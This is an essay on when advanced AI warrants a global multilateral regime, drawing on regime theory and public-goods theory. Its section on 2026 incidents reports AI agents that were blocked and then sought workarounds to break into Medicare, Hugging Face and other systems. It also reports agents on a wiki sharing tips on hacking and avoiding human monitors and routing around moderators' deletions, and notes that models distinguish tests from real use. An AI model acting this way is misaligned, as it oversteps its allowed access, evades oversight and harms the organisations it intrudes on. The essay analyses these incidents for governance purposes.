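# When a technology needs a global multilateral regime: the criteria and their application to advanced AI

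## What a multilateral regime is and why it needs a justification

A multilateral regime is a set of rules and procedures, often with an organisation to run them, through which three or more states govern an issue together. States have built such regimes for issues such as civil aviation, nuclear material and the ozone layer. Most technologies, though, are governed mainly by national law, and people tolerate the differences between countries' rules. Governments and scholars disagree about which approach suits advanced artificial intelligence (AI), and much of the disagreement is about what a regime would do that national law cannot.

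Political scientists usually start from the definition in Stephen Krasner's *Structural Causes and Regime Consequences* (1982), which describes a regime as the principles, norms, rules and decision-making procedures on which states' expectations converge in one area of international relations. Principles are beliefs about facts, causes and right conduct. Norms set out rights and obligations in general terms, rules require or forbid particular acts, and procedures are the ways members make collective decisions. A hypothetical regime for the security of AI models might rest on the principle that a stolen model endangers people in every country, and on the norm that each state is responsible for the developers on its territory. A rule might then require secure storage for models above a certain size, and a procedure might let members revise that size every year. Krasner treats new rules or procedures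 as a change within a regime, and new principles or norms as a change of the regime itself. This distinction is useful for a fast-moving technology because members can replace an outdated technical threshold without renegotiating the principles and norms behind it.

A regime is also broader than a single agreement. In *The Demand for International Regimes*, Keohane (1982) describes regimes as frameworks that help states reach many agreements that would otherwise be difficult or impossible. When the United States, Japan and the European Community cut a particular tariff, for example, they did so within the wider trade regime. Krasner, drawing on Robert Jervis, gives the Korean War as a contrasting case. The belligerents observed limits, such as not bombing sanctuaries, but only while doing so served their short-term interests, so Jervis does not call this a regime. Keohane compares a regime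 to a contract between parties with long-term aims, who often bend or renegotiate the rules and can always leave, which makes it different from a small world government.

Some scholars doubt that regimes have any effect. Susan Strange, writing in the same volume as Krasner, argued that they break down once bargaining power or perceived national interest shifts, and that the word "regime" hides the power relations that actually determine outcomes. Krasner reports that most of the other contributors thought regimes can matter, but chiefly where states acting separately end up with a result that all of them like less than one they could have reached together. Anyone proposing a regime has to show that this condition holds, and large stakes alone are not enough to show it.

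### The forms a regime can take

Regimes differ widely in what their members do together. In a scientific panel, experts assemble evidence and leave the decisions to governments. The United Nations has set one up for AI, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. A standards body, such as the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), publishes technical specifications that firms and regulators can adopt. An inspectorate sends people to check compliance, as the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) does to verify that states are not diverting civilian nuclear material to weapons. In a joint laboratory, members pool money and staff, as European states did when they founded CERN, the particle-physics centre near Geneva. Under a treaty ban, states promise not to do something. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 forbids its members to develop, produce or stockpile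 biological weapons, but it created no inspectorate to check on them.

Proposals for AI cover the whole range. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) considers four scenarios: national regulation, an inspectorate, a treaty modelled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and a US-led partnership of allied governments and companies. Only some of these are global, and national regulation is not a multilateral regime.

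Regimes also differ in structure and legal character. Tallberg, Erman and colleagues (2023), in *The Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, classify arrangements by, among other things, whether they cover one policy area or many, whether they centre on a single institution (as trade does on the World Trade Organization), and whether their rules are hard law, such as treaties, or soft law, such as guidelines and declarations. They describe the existing arrangements for AI as a "regime complex", a set of partly overlapping institutions with no clear hierarchy. Klein and Patrick (2024), in *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence*, expect AI governance to keep this form. If they are right, asking whether AI as a whole needs a single regime is slightly the wrong question, because states may need a regime for some AI problems and not for others.

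### Why national law comes first

A national government has a legislature, courts, inspectors and the power to fine, but there is no equivalent authority at the international level. Most international rules have practical effect only after each member has written them into its own law, so a regime usually adds to national law rather than replacing it.

A government that accepts international rules gives up some sovereignty, flexibility and room to experiment, and it may spend years negotiating those rules. Once it accepts a common rule, it can no longer set its own for a technology used in its schools, courts and armed forces. Negotiating time matters more for AI than for most subjects because the systems under discussion may be obsolete before the negotiations end.

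Less obviously, a single global rule prevents countries from trying different rules and learning from each other's results. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes an "evidence dilemma" in AI policy: early action may entrench measures that do not work, while waiting for proof may leave people exposed to harm. A worldwide rule raises the stakes on both sides, because a good rule protects everyone, while a bad one commits every member to the same mistake until they agree to change it.

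None of this is decisive against regimes, but it does put the burden of proof on whoever proposes an international rule. Keohane points out that a good economist weighs the effort of building an institution against the harm from the market failure it would correct, and the same comparison applies here. The burden is heavier for a ban enforced by inspectors than for a scientific panel, which leaves its members almost entirely free to act as they choose.

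Governments have begun to act while the argument continues. Tallberg and colleagues cite a Council of Europe inventory that lists 154 AI governance initiatives by national authorities between 2015 and 2021, and 166 by international organisations. The second group includes recommendations from UNESCO, the UN's education and science agency, and principles from the OECD, a group of mostly rich economies. Neither document is legally binding, so states gave up little by agreeing to them, which probably helps explain why they did.

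### Four lists of criteria

Several literatures have tried to say when the burden of proof is met, and they start from different worries.

The European Union has put its answer into law as the principle of subsidiarity, in Article 5(3) of the Treaty on European Union (*Title I Common Provisions*). Outside the areas where the Union alone may act, it acts only if member states cannot sufficiently achieve the aim themselves and the Union can achieve it better "by reason of the scale or effects of the proposed action". The principle is meant to keep decisions as close to the citizen as possible, according to EUR-Lex's *Principle of subsidiarity*.

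Economists ask instead what kind of good is at stake. In their 1999 book *Global Public Goods*, Inge Kaul, Isabelle Grunberg and Marc Stern set two criteria (quoted in EPAR 2016, a review of definitions by a University of Washington policy research group). First, one person's use must leave no less for others, and nobody can be excluded. Second, the benefits must reach more than one group of countries, several or preferably all population groups, and both present and future generations. An article from the Global Policy Forum gives the eradication of smallpox as an example and says such goods run short because it is often rational to let others pay first. Simonis's (2000) review, *Global Public Goods*, reports that the book's editors also saw three gaps in how states cooperate. Policy stops at national borders but problems cross them (the jurisdictional gap), many of those affected have no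 voice (the participation gap), and states lack sufficient reason to contribute (the incentive gap).

Keohane derived his list by inverting a theorem. The economist Ronald Coase had shown that when one party's actions harm another, the two can still bargain their way to an efficient result, provided that the law makes clear who is liable, everyone has perfect information and bargaining costs nothing. States in such a world would need no regimes, because they could strike each deal as it came up. A regime is therefore worth having only if at least one of the three conditions fails. Keohane concedes that in world politics all three always fail, so the list can't rule out any regime as a yes-or-no test. It is more useful for asking how much a particular regime could clarify liability, improve information or lower bargaining costs. Keohane's further condition, that the essential members must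 have enough interests in common for an agreement to benefit each of them, does exclude some cases.

Of the four lists, only the one in *What Should Be Internationalised in AI Governance?* (Dennis, Clare and colleagues, 2024) was drawn up for AI. It names four factors that give states a reason to govern together. Cross-border externalities are costs or benefits that fall on people in another country. Regulatory arbitrage means moving an activity to the country with the laxest rules. Uneven governance capacity means that some states cannot oversee the technology properly, which CFG, a European think tank, describes as a source of vulnerability for the whole system. Interoperability is the need for national rules and technical systems to work together. The paper applies these factors to nine policy areas and finds a strong case for international action in some and a weaker or mixed one in others.

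The four lists overlap enough to fit into six criteria. The table shows where each item goes; a dash means the list has no such item.

| Criterion | EU subsidiarity test | Kaul, Grunberg and Stern | Keohane | Dennis and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stakes that cross borders | "Effects" of the action | Benefits reach nearly all countries, peoples and generations | States constantly impinge on one another's interests | Cross-border externalities |
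| Outcomes no state can secure alone | Member states cannot achieve the aim sufficiently | Nobody can exclude non-payers, so supply falls short | Joint gains that separate action misses | Uneven governance capacity |
| Competition that deters states from acting alone | – | – | – | Regulatory arbitrage |
| Costs worth sharing | "Scale" of the action | Incentive gap (finance) | Bargaining and organisation costs | Interoperability |
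| Compliance that can be checked | – | – | Costly information; no clear liability | – |
| Participation that can be sustained | – | Participation gap; incentive gap | Each member at least as well off inside as outside | – |

A few of these placements are debatable. Interoperability is under shared costs because incompatible rules mostly cost money. *Position* (2026), which argues for ISO-like technical standards for AI, describes a system that one jurisdiction classes as low-risk and another as high-risk. Its developer pays for duplicate assessments and faces barriers to selling abroad. Uneven capacity could go in the same row, since others might share the cost of training a weaker state's regulators.

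The empty cells matter more than the borderline ones. The subsidiarity test doesn't cover checking compliance or keeping members in. It hardly needs to, because the European Union already has courts, a Commission that pursues breaches and a settled membership. Anyone who applies the test globally can't rely on these. The list from Dennis and colleagues has the same two cells empty because it covers only what pushes states towards cooperation, not whether the cooperation would hold.

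### Need, feasibility and form

The first four criteria concern need, or whether states would be worse off without a regime. Checkable compliance and sustained participation concern feasibility, or whether a regime could work. Keohane similarly distinguishes the demand for regimes from their supply, though he warns that the terms are a metaphor, since the same states both demand and supply them.

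A problem can pass one test and fail the other, as biological weapons do. They pass the test of need because an engineered pathogen would spread across borders and no state can protect itself by disarming alone. But compliance is hard to check, because equipment that makes vaccines can also make weapons. Negotiations on an inspection protocol for the Biological Weapons Convention collapsed in 2001 after the United States rejected the draft, leaving states with little means of knowing who complies with the ban.

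The reverse is true of faulty welfare software, where the harm has been serious but a treaty would have added little. Tallberg and colleagues cite Australia's "Robodebt" scheme, which led the government to rescind 400,000 wrongly issued debts, and a Dutch algorithm that pushed tens of thousands of families into poverty by mistakenly demanding that they repay child benefits. States could write a treaty on such systems and check compliance fairly easily, since the operators are public agencies with records. But the victims lived under the government that had harmed them, and that government could repair the fault by itself and, in the Dutch case, also resigned.

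Showing that a danger is global does not settle what form a regime should take, because a shared danger is compatible with any of the forms described above. A good deal of writing about AI nevertheless moves straight from the need for a regime to a particular form, such as an inspectorate. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) starts instead from functions: building consensus about opportunities and risks, setting norms and standards, widening access to the technology, and developing it jointly. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) similarly starts from specific problems. For disagreement about how serious a risk is, it proposes a common classification modelled on the scale the IAEA uses to rate nuclear accidents. For tracing AI-generated content, it proposes ISO-style technical standards, and for cross-border police work, something like the Budapest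 Convention, a treaty on cybercrime.

The EU treaty also has a rule for this stage, the principle of proportionality in Article 5(4), under which the content and form of Union action may not exceed what its objectives require. Applied to AI, this principle would favour the lightest arrangement that works. That is a sensible starting point, but it doesn't help when states refuse to join even the lightest arrangement that would work.

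### What frontier AI is

"Frontier AI" means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A general-purpose model can do many kinds of work, such as writing text, producing computer code, analysing images or operating software. A handful of companies build the leading models, mostly in the United States (including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google) and China (including DeepSeek and Alibaba), with a few in Europe (including Mistral in France). Building one takes very large amounts of data, scarce specialist staff and "compute", the processing power that engineers measure in operations (FLOP) or chips. Bengio and colleagues report that the first stage of training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and that developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Training costs have grown about 3.5-fold a year since 2020,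 a rate that would take the largest training runs past $1 billion by 2027. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025*, from the UN telecommunications agency ITU, finds almost no AI computing hubs in Africa or South America, and none in more than 150 countries.

AI's users are far more widely spread than its developers. At least 700 million people were using leading AI systems every week by early 2026, according to Bengio and colleagues, though use was probably still below 10% of the population across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America. Most people reach a model through a website or an app, which sends their request to a data centre, possibly on another continent, and returns the answer. Businesses abroad can also connect their own software to the model through a programming interface and sell the result under another name. In both cases the model stays on machines that the developer or its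 cloud provider controls, so the developer can watch for misuse, change the safeguards or cut off access. Other developers publish their model's "weights", the numbers adjusted in training that determine how the model behaves. Anyone with suitable hardware, in any country, can then download this open-weight model, run it privately and alter it, including by removing its safeguards, and the developer cannot recall the copies.

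## Harms and benefits that cross borders

A safeguard decision by a developer in San Francisco or Hangzhou can help or hurt people on another continent. When Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, backed a joint call for control of frontier AI in September 2026, he made the common argument that effective safeguards will require international cooperation because the risks cross borders (The Straits Times, *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control*). This is true of some cross-border risks but not others, and simple arithmetic helps to tell them apart.

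### Why each country does too little

Imagine ten identical countries. One unit of precaution, such as an extra month of security testing before a model's release, costs the country that takes it 2.5 and gives each of the ten countries a benefit of 1 in avoided damage. A country that acts alone therefore loses 1.5, while the ten countries together gain 7.5, which is the total benefit of 10 minus the cost of 2.5. A government that counts only its own citizens' gains will decline to act, and the other nine will decline for the same reason. If all ten took the precaution, each would receive 10 at a cost of 2.5, though this example does not address whether they could sustain such an agreement.

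Self-interest produces too little precaution only when a precaution costs more than the benefit to the country taking it but less than the total benefit to all countries. With *n* identical countries, a benefit of *b* to each and a cost of *c*, this condition is *b* < *c* < *nb*, or 1 < 2.5 < 10 in the example. If the cost were 0.8, every country would take the precaution for its own sake, and foreigners would benefit without a treaty. If the cost were 12, taking the precaution would leave the world worse off.

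Real countries differ in size, which changes the result. Suppose one of the ten has a large economy that runs on vulnerable software, so it gains 3 from the precaution instead of 1. It will then pay the 2.5 cost on its own. The United States is in something like this position, because a dangerous American model would endanger many Americans. So the externality argument applies only to precautions that protect foreigners but cost the United States or China more than that country gains. Nobody has measured how many precautions meet that condition.

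The condition also applies to benefits. A country that funds and publishes research on making models safer bears the whole cost but receives only part of the benefit. Publishing a model can also benefit other countries. In July 2026, Hugging Face, an American company that hosts AI models and datasets, needed to analyse an intrusion into its systems. The safety filters on commercial models blocked its requests because the logs contained real attack code. Its staff turned to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, according to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026). The same model was available to attackers, so a rule against publishing would remove a cross-border benefit along with a cross-border harm.

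### Why crossing a border is not enough

Many effects cross borders without requiring a treaty. For example, translation software made in one country can take work from translators in another, but the translators' customers gain from lower prices. Economists distinguish this kind of harm from others because the losses have matching gains elsewhere, so total welfare need not fall. The translators' government can also support them through its own taxes and training schemes.

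Even a true externality may be too small to justify years of negotiation. Spam email crosses borders constantly, for example, and people mostly put up with what their filters miss. The size of a harm should be weighted by its probability, since a 1% chance of losing 1,000 is as bad on average as a certain loss of 10. For the worst AI risks, estimates of both probability and severity vary enormously, so people who agree that a harm must be large enough to justify negotiation can still disagree about whether these risks are.

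It also matters whether anyone can trace the harm to its source. A victim who knows the source can demand compensation, and if the source has to pay, it has a reason to prevent damage abroad. In the ten-country example, a country liable for the 9 units of avoidable damage abroad would spend 2.5 to prevent them. Two governments can settle such a claim between themselves, but not when many sources contribute to one harm or when nobody knows who caused it.

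The best policy also depends on whether the receiving state can stop the harm at its own border or at the edge of its own computer networks. Suppose each of the ten countries could get the same protection by spending 0.2 on its own defences. The total would be 2, which is less than the 2.5 that precaution at the source costs, so national defence is the better policy. If defence costs 0.6 per country, each will still buy it, because 0.6 is less than the benefit of 1, but together they will spend 6 on protection that was available for 2.5. If no defence works at any price, only precaution at the source can prevent the harm.

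### The no-harm rule

International law has had a rule on cross-border damage since the Trail smelter arbitration. In the 1920s and 1930s, a lead and zinc smelter at Trail, British Columbia, sent sulphur dioxide down the Columbia River valley into Washington State, where it damaged crops and timber. Canada and the United States took the dispute to a three-member tribunal, which awarded the United States $78,000 in 1938. In 1941 the tribunal held that no state may use its territory, or let others use it, in a way that causes injury by fumes in another state, if the injury is serious and clear and convincing evidence establishes it. The tribunal also required controls on the smelter.

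Later declarations and judgments extended the rule to environmental damage in general. The International Court of Justice treats it as a duty of due diligence. A state must take reasonable measures to prevent significant harm from activities on its territory, but it need not guarantee that no harm will occur.

The tribunal's two limits correspond to the questions of size and tracing, and the smelter case met both easily. The fumes came from a single plant, and both governments accepted the tribunal's authority. AI cases will seldom be so simple. The rule binds states, not companies, so a country harmed by an American model would have to show that the United States had failed to take reasonable care, and it could not bring the United States before an international court without American consent. Governments also disagree about whether the duty covers computer networks. A UN group of government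 experts wrote in 2015 that states should not knowingly let others use their territory for wrongful acts through such networks, but it listed this as a voluntary norm. The UN's International Law Commission limited its 2001 articles on preventing cross-border harm to harm caused through an activity's "physical consequences", which describes toxic fumes much better than data theft.

### How AI reaches other countries

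When people use a foreign developer's model through a website or programming interface, their government still has some leverage, because the developer wants to keep them as customers. In 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data. OpenAI withdrew ChatGPT from Italy for about four weeks and restored it after making changes. Italy needed no treaty to get those changes, but such an order cannot stop someone in a third country from using the same service to defraud Italians.

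A state has far less control over a foreign AI model once its weights have been published or stolen. It can prosecute people who misuse the model on its territory, but it can't realistically keep out a file that anyone can copy. Any effective precaution has to come before the weights leave the developer, so the decision is made in the developer's country, which bears only part of the resulting harm.

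An AI agent carries out a task over many steps, browsing websites and running code with little supervision. It can affect a country where its developer has no customers. The developer needs no licence there, so the country's regulator has none to withdraw, and the people whose systems the agent enters have no contract with the developer to enforce.

People can also deliberately misuse AI by any of these routes. Bengio and colleagues report that, according to AI companies' own security analyses, criminals and groups associated with states use AI tools in cyber operations. Defenders can often respond by repairing the exploited software. An engineered disease would be far harder to keep out of a country, since travellers carry infections before they have symptoms. The evidence that AI would help people create one is weaker than the argument that it could. Several companies released models in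 2025 with extra safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons, but the tests did not show that they would. Bengio and colleagues also warn that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so reassuring test results also deserve some suspicion.

Tallberg and colleagues add that military AI, such as weapons that select targets without human involvement, could shift the balance of power between states. They expect demands for global rules to persist because AI's effects cross regions and its main developers are based in different parts of the world. A rule that covers only Europe would do little about either problem.

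### The incidents of 2026

Until 2026, the claim that autonomous agents can cause harm across borders rested mostly on experiments and forecasts. Several incidents that year provided real-world evidence for it, though the evidence was narrower than the headlines suggested.

On 16 July, Hugging Face announced that an autonomous AI system had broken into part of its infrastructure and reached some internal datasets and credentials. It had found no tampering with the public models and datasets on its site, and had reported the intrusion to law enforcement without knowing whose model was responsible. Five days later, OpenAI said its own models were responsible (The Record, *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*). OpenAI (2026) said the breach happened during a model evaluation. Hugging Face later dated the hacking to 9–13 July and counted more than 17,600 actions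 (Washington Examiner, *Hugging Face says OpenAI agent was in system days before attack*).

This incident, though prominent, is a poor example of a cross-border harm. Both companies are American, so American courts and police can deal with them, and Hugging Face detected the intrusion and removed the attacker by itself. The five-day gap is still relevant to cross-border harms, because an expert victim with a full log of the attack could not identify its source until the source came forward. A foreign government would have had no better means of identifying it.

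The case in Australia crossed a border. Australian Prime Minister Anthony Albanese told reporters in New York (*Press conference*, 2026) that on 18 June an internal OpenAI model researching public spending on medicine was repeatedly blocked and looked for workarounds. It gained unauthorised access to a statistics portal of Medicare, the national health insurance scheme, where it read public and non-public files and wrote files to the server. Albanese said investigators did not believe it had reached any personal information.

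The timeline of OpenAI's Medicare breach is more troubling than the intrusion itself. *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026) draws the timeline from documents that the government tabled in parliament. OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August. It notified Australia on 10 September, 83 days after the event by Australian dates, by emailing an address that receives security tips from the public. Staff first saw the message the next afternoon, and the news reached the prime minister's office nine days after the email. At a parliamentary hearing in Sydney, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, agreed that Australia might never have discovered the breach without the email. He also confirmed that agents had accessed data in at least five federal and state government websites. *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*, also from Information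 Age, reports that OpenAI had informed more than 100 organisations worldwide of similar incidents.

So a developer in one country can affect a government in another without either intending or noticing it. But the damage was slight, and part of the remedy was domestic, since a more secure server might have prevented the breach. Kwon called it "not super-sophisticated", and The Straits Times' *OpenAI Australia data breach reinforces PM Albanese's AI safeguards push* (2026) describes gaps in Australia's cyberdefences and in its oversight of AI.

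In another case, outside researchers led by the Nightingale Collective found roughly 17,000 posts by AI agents on DSEwiki, a German site for software developers that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* reports that about 98.5% of the edits came from Microsoft cloud addresses, and that OpenAI acknowledged in September that it had not publicly disclosed the episode. The agents exchanged tips on cheating, hacking and avoiding human monitors, according to Fortune (2026). When the site's moderators began deleting pages in June, one agent posted a workaround for the others. The harm to Germany was negligible, but the researchers could trace the activity only because a wiki keeps a public history of its edits, and government servers and company networks have no such public record.

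Other developers checked their own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed on 30 July that Claude models had entered the real systems of three organisations during tests. The earliest incident dated from April, and the models wrongly assumed that they were still in a simulation, according to Mexico Business News' *Anthropic Reveals Claude Breached Three Companies*. The company found all three incidents within two days of starting its review and told the victims on 27 July. Chan's *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing* (2026) reports that the review covered more than 141,000 test runs. Chan's *Anthropic discloses that Claude broke out of its cage* (2026) adds that two of the three victims had not noticed. Meta also revealed that its models had hacked other organisations during testing, according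 to The Straits Times. These disclosures make it hard to treat the problem as one company's carelessness. They are much weaker evidence that the harm crosses borders, since a test that reaches the open internet may hit a domestic target as easily as a foreign one.

None of these incidents caused nearly enough harm to satisfy a Trail Smelter tribunal. They matter for what they show about tracing and defence. A malicious operator would have had no reason to send the email.

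### The view that most harms are local

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by contrast, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to change societies as deeply as electricity did, but over decades, because organisations adopt new tools slowly, especially where mistakes are dangerous. On this view, most failures will come from a particular bank or hospital deploying a system badly, and that sector's regulator can deal with them. Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that developers can prevent misuse by training models to refuse. A salesman and a fraudster can ask for the same persuasive email, with nothing in the request to distinguish them, so they would put the main defences downstream, in email filters and software repairs. They favour resilience, the capacity to limit damage and recover from it, over keeping the technology in a few hands, which they consider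 hard to enforce and likely to concentrate power.

The 2026 incidents give this view some support. The victims recovered by ordinary means, closing the vulnerable paths and replacing stolen credentials, which they would have had to do themselves even with a treaty in place. Kwon himself advised Australian organisations to invest more in protecting their websites.

Scott Alexander and the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, replied in *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025) that individuals adopt AI much faster than their institutions do, and that the most dangerous developments could occur inside AI laboratories, where slow adoption elsewhere offers no protection. Members of the two camps later agreed in a joint article that today's systems are still a normal technology and that much stronger AI, if it arrived soon, would not be. Their remaining disagreement is largely about how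 likely such AI is to arrive soon.

Events have favoured the critics on the narrower point about laboratories. OpenAI's agent in the Medicare portal was an internal model, and Anthropic was testing its agents. These systems caused trouble without any hospital or ministry having to adopt them.

A regime may still be needed even if most harms are local, because the externality condition applies to each harm separately. One engineered pathogen may be an international matter even if a thousand faulty welfare decisions are a purely national one. Resilience also depends on information, and Australia couldn't repair a weakness that was known only to people in California. The Australian government is considering a law that would make companies report such incidents, and OpenAI has said it would welcome one. National law may well be enough for a company with a large business in Australia, but it would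 do much less about a developer with no presence there or about weights that someone has already copied. Narayanan and Kapoor are probably right about most of AI policy, except for a smaller set of problems where warnings must cross borders or the damage is too great to recover from.

### Whether affected states deserve a say

A country may also object that cross-border risk is unfair. People in Kenya or Latvia may bear some of the danger from models built in the United States and China, where they cannot vote. Tallberg and colleagues argue that global AI governance should meet standards such as democracy and justice, both in how states make the rules and in the rules' effects. A principle in political philosophy, that everyone whose interests a decision affects should have some part in making it, would support the fairness objection.

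The demand has become prominent. AI came up in 128 of the 194 statements at the UN General Assembly's high-level week in September 2026, compared with five delegations four years earlier, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). On 21 September, leaders of 20 countries and the European Union issued the declaration that Wong supported. It asks UN members to explore an international institution that would set standards, enable verification and bring states together when AI systems cross certain capability thresholds. The signatories include Australia, Kenya and Latvia, but not the United States or China.

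Robert Goodin argued in *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives* (2007) that the principle of giving a say to everyone a decision affects would, taken strictly, give everybody a vote on everything, because almost any decision might affect almost anyone. American interest rates affect Kenyans, for example, but few people conclude that Kenya should help set them. The case for a global AI regime therefore has to show how AI differs from the ordinary influence of large countries on small ones.

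A country's claim to a say over a foreign technology plausibly depends on whether it can keep the effects out. Italy could block ChatGPT, so it had less need for a say in OpenAI's decisions. No country can block a pandemic or an agent that its officials don't detect. The claim is therefore strongest for the harms that national defences handle worst, and much weaker for products that a government could block.

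Affected states can also have a say without having a vote. Under the International Law Commission's 2001 articles, a state that plans to allow a hazardous activity must assess the risk, notify the states likely to be harmed and consult them on prevention. If they cannot agree, the state may still go ahead, provided it takes their interests into account. Applied to AI, these rules would give Australia a right to prompt warning and a hearing, but no power to block an American model. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the UN Security Council on 23 September that international dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". His objection applies most strongly to an institution that could overrule the US government, and much less to a duty to warn and consult, which would leave the final decision with that government.

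## When no state can secure the outcome alone

A government may be willing to pay for an outcome and still be unable to get it. In the ten-country example above, the country with the vulnerable economy paid for a precaution by itself, and the other nine also benefited. That works only if one country's effort is enough to produce the result. Whether it is enough depends on how countries' efforts combine, which varies a good deal from one problem to another.

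### How national efforts combine

Economists traditionally assumed that the amount of a public good was the sum of everyone's contributions. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, showed that other rules matter in practice. If each person looks after one link of a chain, the chain is only as strong as its weakest link. If many people pursue a single prize that would benefit everyone, only the best attempt counts. Barrett (2007), in *Why Cooperate?*, applied this kind of reasoning to states, using examples that include polio, asteroids and climate change.

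Let *q* be one country's effort and *Q* the amount of the good that every country enjoys. Suppose five countries make efforts of 9, 9, 9, 9 and 2.

| How efforts combine | Formula | Result | Whose extra unit raises the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summation | *Q* = Σ*q* | 38 | Any country's (to 39) |
| Weakest link | *Q* = min *q* | 2 | Only that of the country at 2 (to 3) |
| Best shot | *Q* = max *q* | 9 | That of any country at 9 (to 10) |

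If the four leading countries all doubled their efforts, a weakest-link good would stay at 2, because its level depends on the country that does least. A best-shot good depends only on the highest effort, so it would stay at 9 even if the fifth country raised its effort from 2 to 8. Every country's effort adds to a summation good, but a country at 9 supplies less than a quarter of the total and cannot make up for a lack of effort by the others.

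Barrett gives agreement on a common standard its own chapter because it depends mainly on countries making the same choice, rather than on their combined effort. In his chapter of the International Task Force on Global Public Goods' *Cross-Cutting Issues* (2006), he uses driving as an example. Gibraltar moved to the right-hand side of the road in 1929 to match Spain, and Sweden did the same in 1967 to match its neighbours. Nobody had to enforce either decision, because a country that drives on the opposite side from its neighbours mostly harms itself.

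The temptation to free-ride, or enjoy a shared benefit without contributing to it, also differs between the types. Hirshleifer found that, compared with summation, undersupply is milder for weakest-link goods and worse for best-shot goods. A country that shirks on a weakest-link good lowers the result for itself, because no one else's effort can replace its own, whereas it benefits just as much from a best-shot good if another country supplies it. *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods* (Harrison and Hirshleifer, 1989) reports laboratory experiments with people that strongly confirmed these predictions. The results apply only partly to states, because a government may be the weakest link through poverty or civil war rather than a wish to free-ride.

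### Smallpox and asteroids

Smallpox killed between 1.5 and 2 million people in 1967. Barrett's chapter for the International Task Force on Global Public Goods cites an estimate that eradicating it was worth about $1.35 billion a year to the world. At a discount rate of 3%, the present value of that permanent gain is $1.35 billion / 0.03, or $45 billion. International assistance came to $98 million, which gives a benefit-cost ratio of 459 to 1. That ratio is too high because it leaves out spending by the poor countries where the disease was still common, which paid about two-thirds of the cost of eliminating it within their borders. Including their share would lower the ratio to roughly 150 to 1.

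The United States alone gained about $150 million a year, more than the one-off cost of the assistance, so it could have funded all the assistance out of self-interest. But American money could not have eradicated smallpox by itself, because the disease had to disappear from every country at the same time, which meant reaching people in places where the United States had no authority. The same volume suggests that eradication may have been possible only because of a break in Sudan's long civil war, which the World Health Organization (WHO) had no power to bring about.

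Barrett argues that most governments did not need threats to take part in smallpox eradication. Rich countries had already eliminated the disease at home while it persisted abroad, and the last country to harbour it would gain a great deal by eliminating it, since it could then stop vaccinating. Some poor countries lacked the means, so an international programme that provided money and expertise was more useful than one that imposed penalties.

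Asteroid defence is different because one capable state can protect everyone. In 2022 NASA crashed a spacecraft into the small asteroid Dimorphos and shortened its orbit around a larger one by about half an hour. The United States would have good reason to deflect an asteroid that threatened the whole planet, whether or not others paid. But Anomaly (2009), in a review of *Why Cooperate?*, points out that leaders of capable states would rather leave the cost to each other, so goods that one state could provide alone can still be undersupplied. States without rockets would also want some say in how others use theirs, because a deflection that only partly worked could move the point of impact from one country to another.

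### Matching the institution to the good

Providing a weakest-link good, such as smallpox eradication, requires helping whichever country is doing least. Barrett thinks treaties suit such goods badly because states can decline to join, and providing these goods often requires every state to take part. The WHO's constitution partly avoids this problem, because health regulations adopted by its assembly bind every member by default unless it explicitly rejects them.

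For a best-shot good, it makes sense to finance whoever is best placed to succeed. Often no institution is necessary. Barrett says this holds when the largest beneficiary gains more than the good costs, as the United States did with polio vaccines. If no single country gains that much, several can pool their money, as the members of CERN do. Either way, the countries that pay tend to choose the problem. Barrett cites a finding that in 2000 only 10% of global health research funding went to the 90% of the disease burden that affects the world's poorest people. A best-shot good may therefore be abundant and still do little for countries that did not help produce it.

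Summation goods usually call for limits on every major contributor to the problem. Anomaly notes that Monaco and Montenegro emit too little to affect the climate significantly, so a climate agreement could leave them out, though a vaccination campaign could not. A coordination problem may need only a published standard and a forum for choosing it. The choice deserves some care, because a poor standard can persist once everyone has adopted it. Barrett mentions the claim that the QWERTY keyboard is an example.

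### Which AI goods belong to which type

Keeping dangerous models from spreading looks like a weakest-link good. If five countries host a model that could help someone make a pathogen, and four guard its weights perfectly, one copy published or stolen in the fifth would defeat the effort. Barrett puts defence against bioterrorism in the same class. He predicts that states, unable to rely on each other, will underspend on prevention and put more into limiting the damage, for instance by stockpiling vaccines.

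But only the countries that host such models belong in the formula. If each of 190 countries independently had a 99% chance of doing its part, the chance that all of them would succeed would be 0.99 to the power of 190, or about 15%. With three countries, it would be about 97%. A regime for containing AI models could therefore be far smaller than a campaign against a disease, as long as few countries can build such models.

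The pure weakest-link formula is probably too strict as well. Cornes (2007), in *Weak Links, Good Shots*, treats Hirshleifer's types as extreme cases and studies "weaker-link" goods in between, where the smallest effort matters most but the others still matter. Model security may be like this. A leak of last year's model does less harm than a leak of the newest one, and if other developers soon match the stolen model anyway, security can at most delay the spread of its capabilities. Narayanan and Kapoor, who doubt that governments can keep AI in a few hands, would put little value on that delay, but someone worried about engineered pathogens could value it highly because even a year would give time to prepare vaccines and screening.

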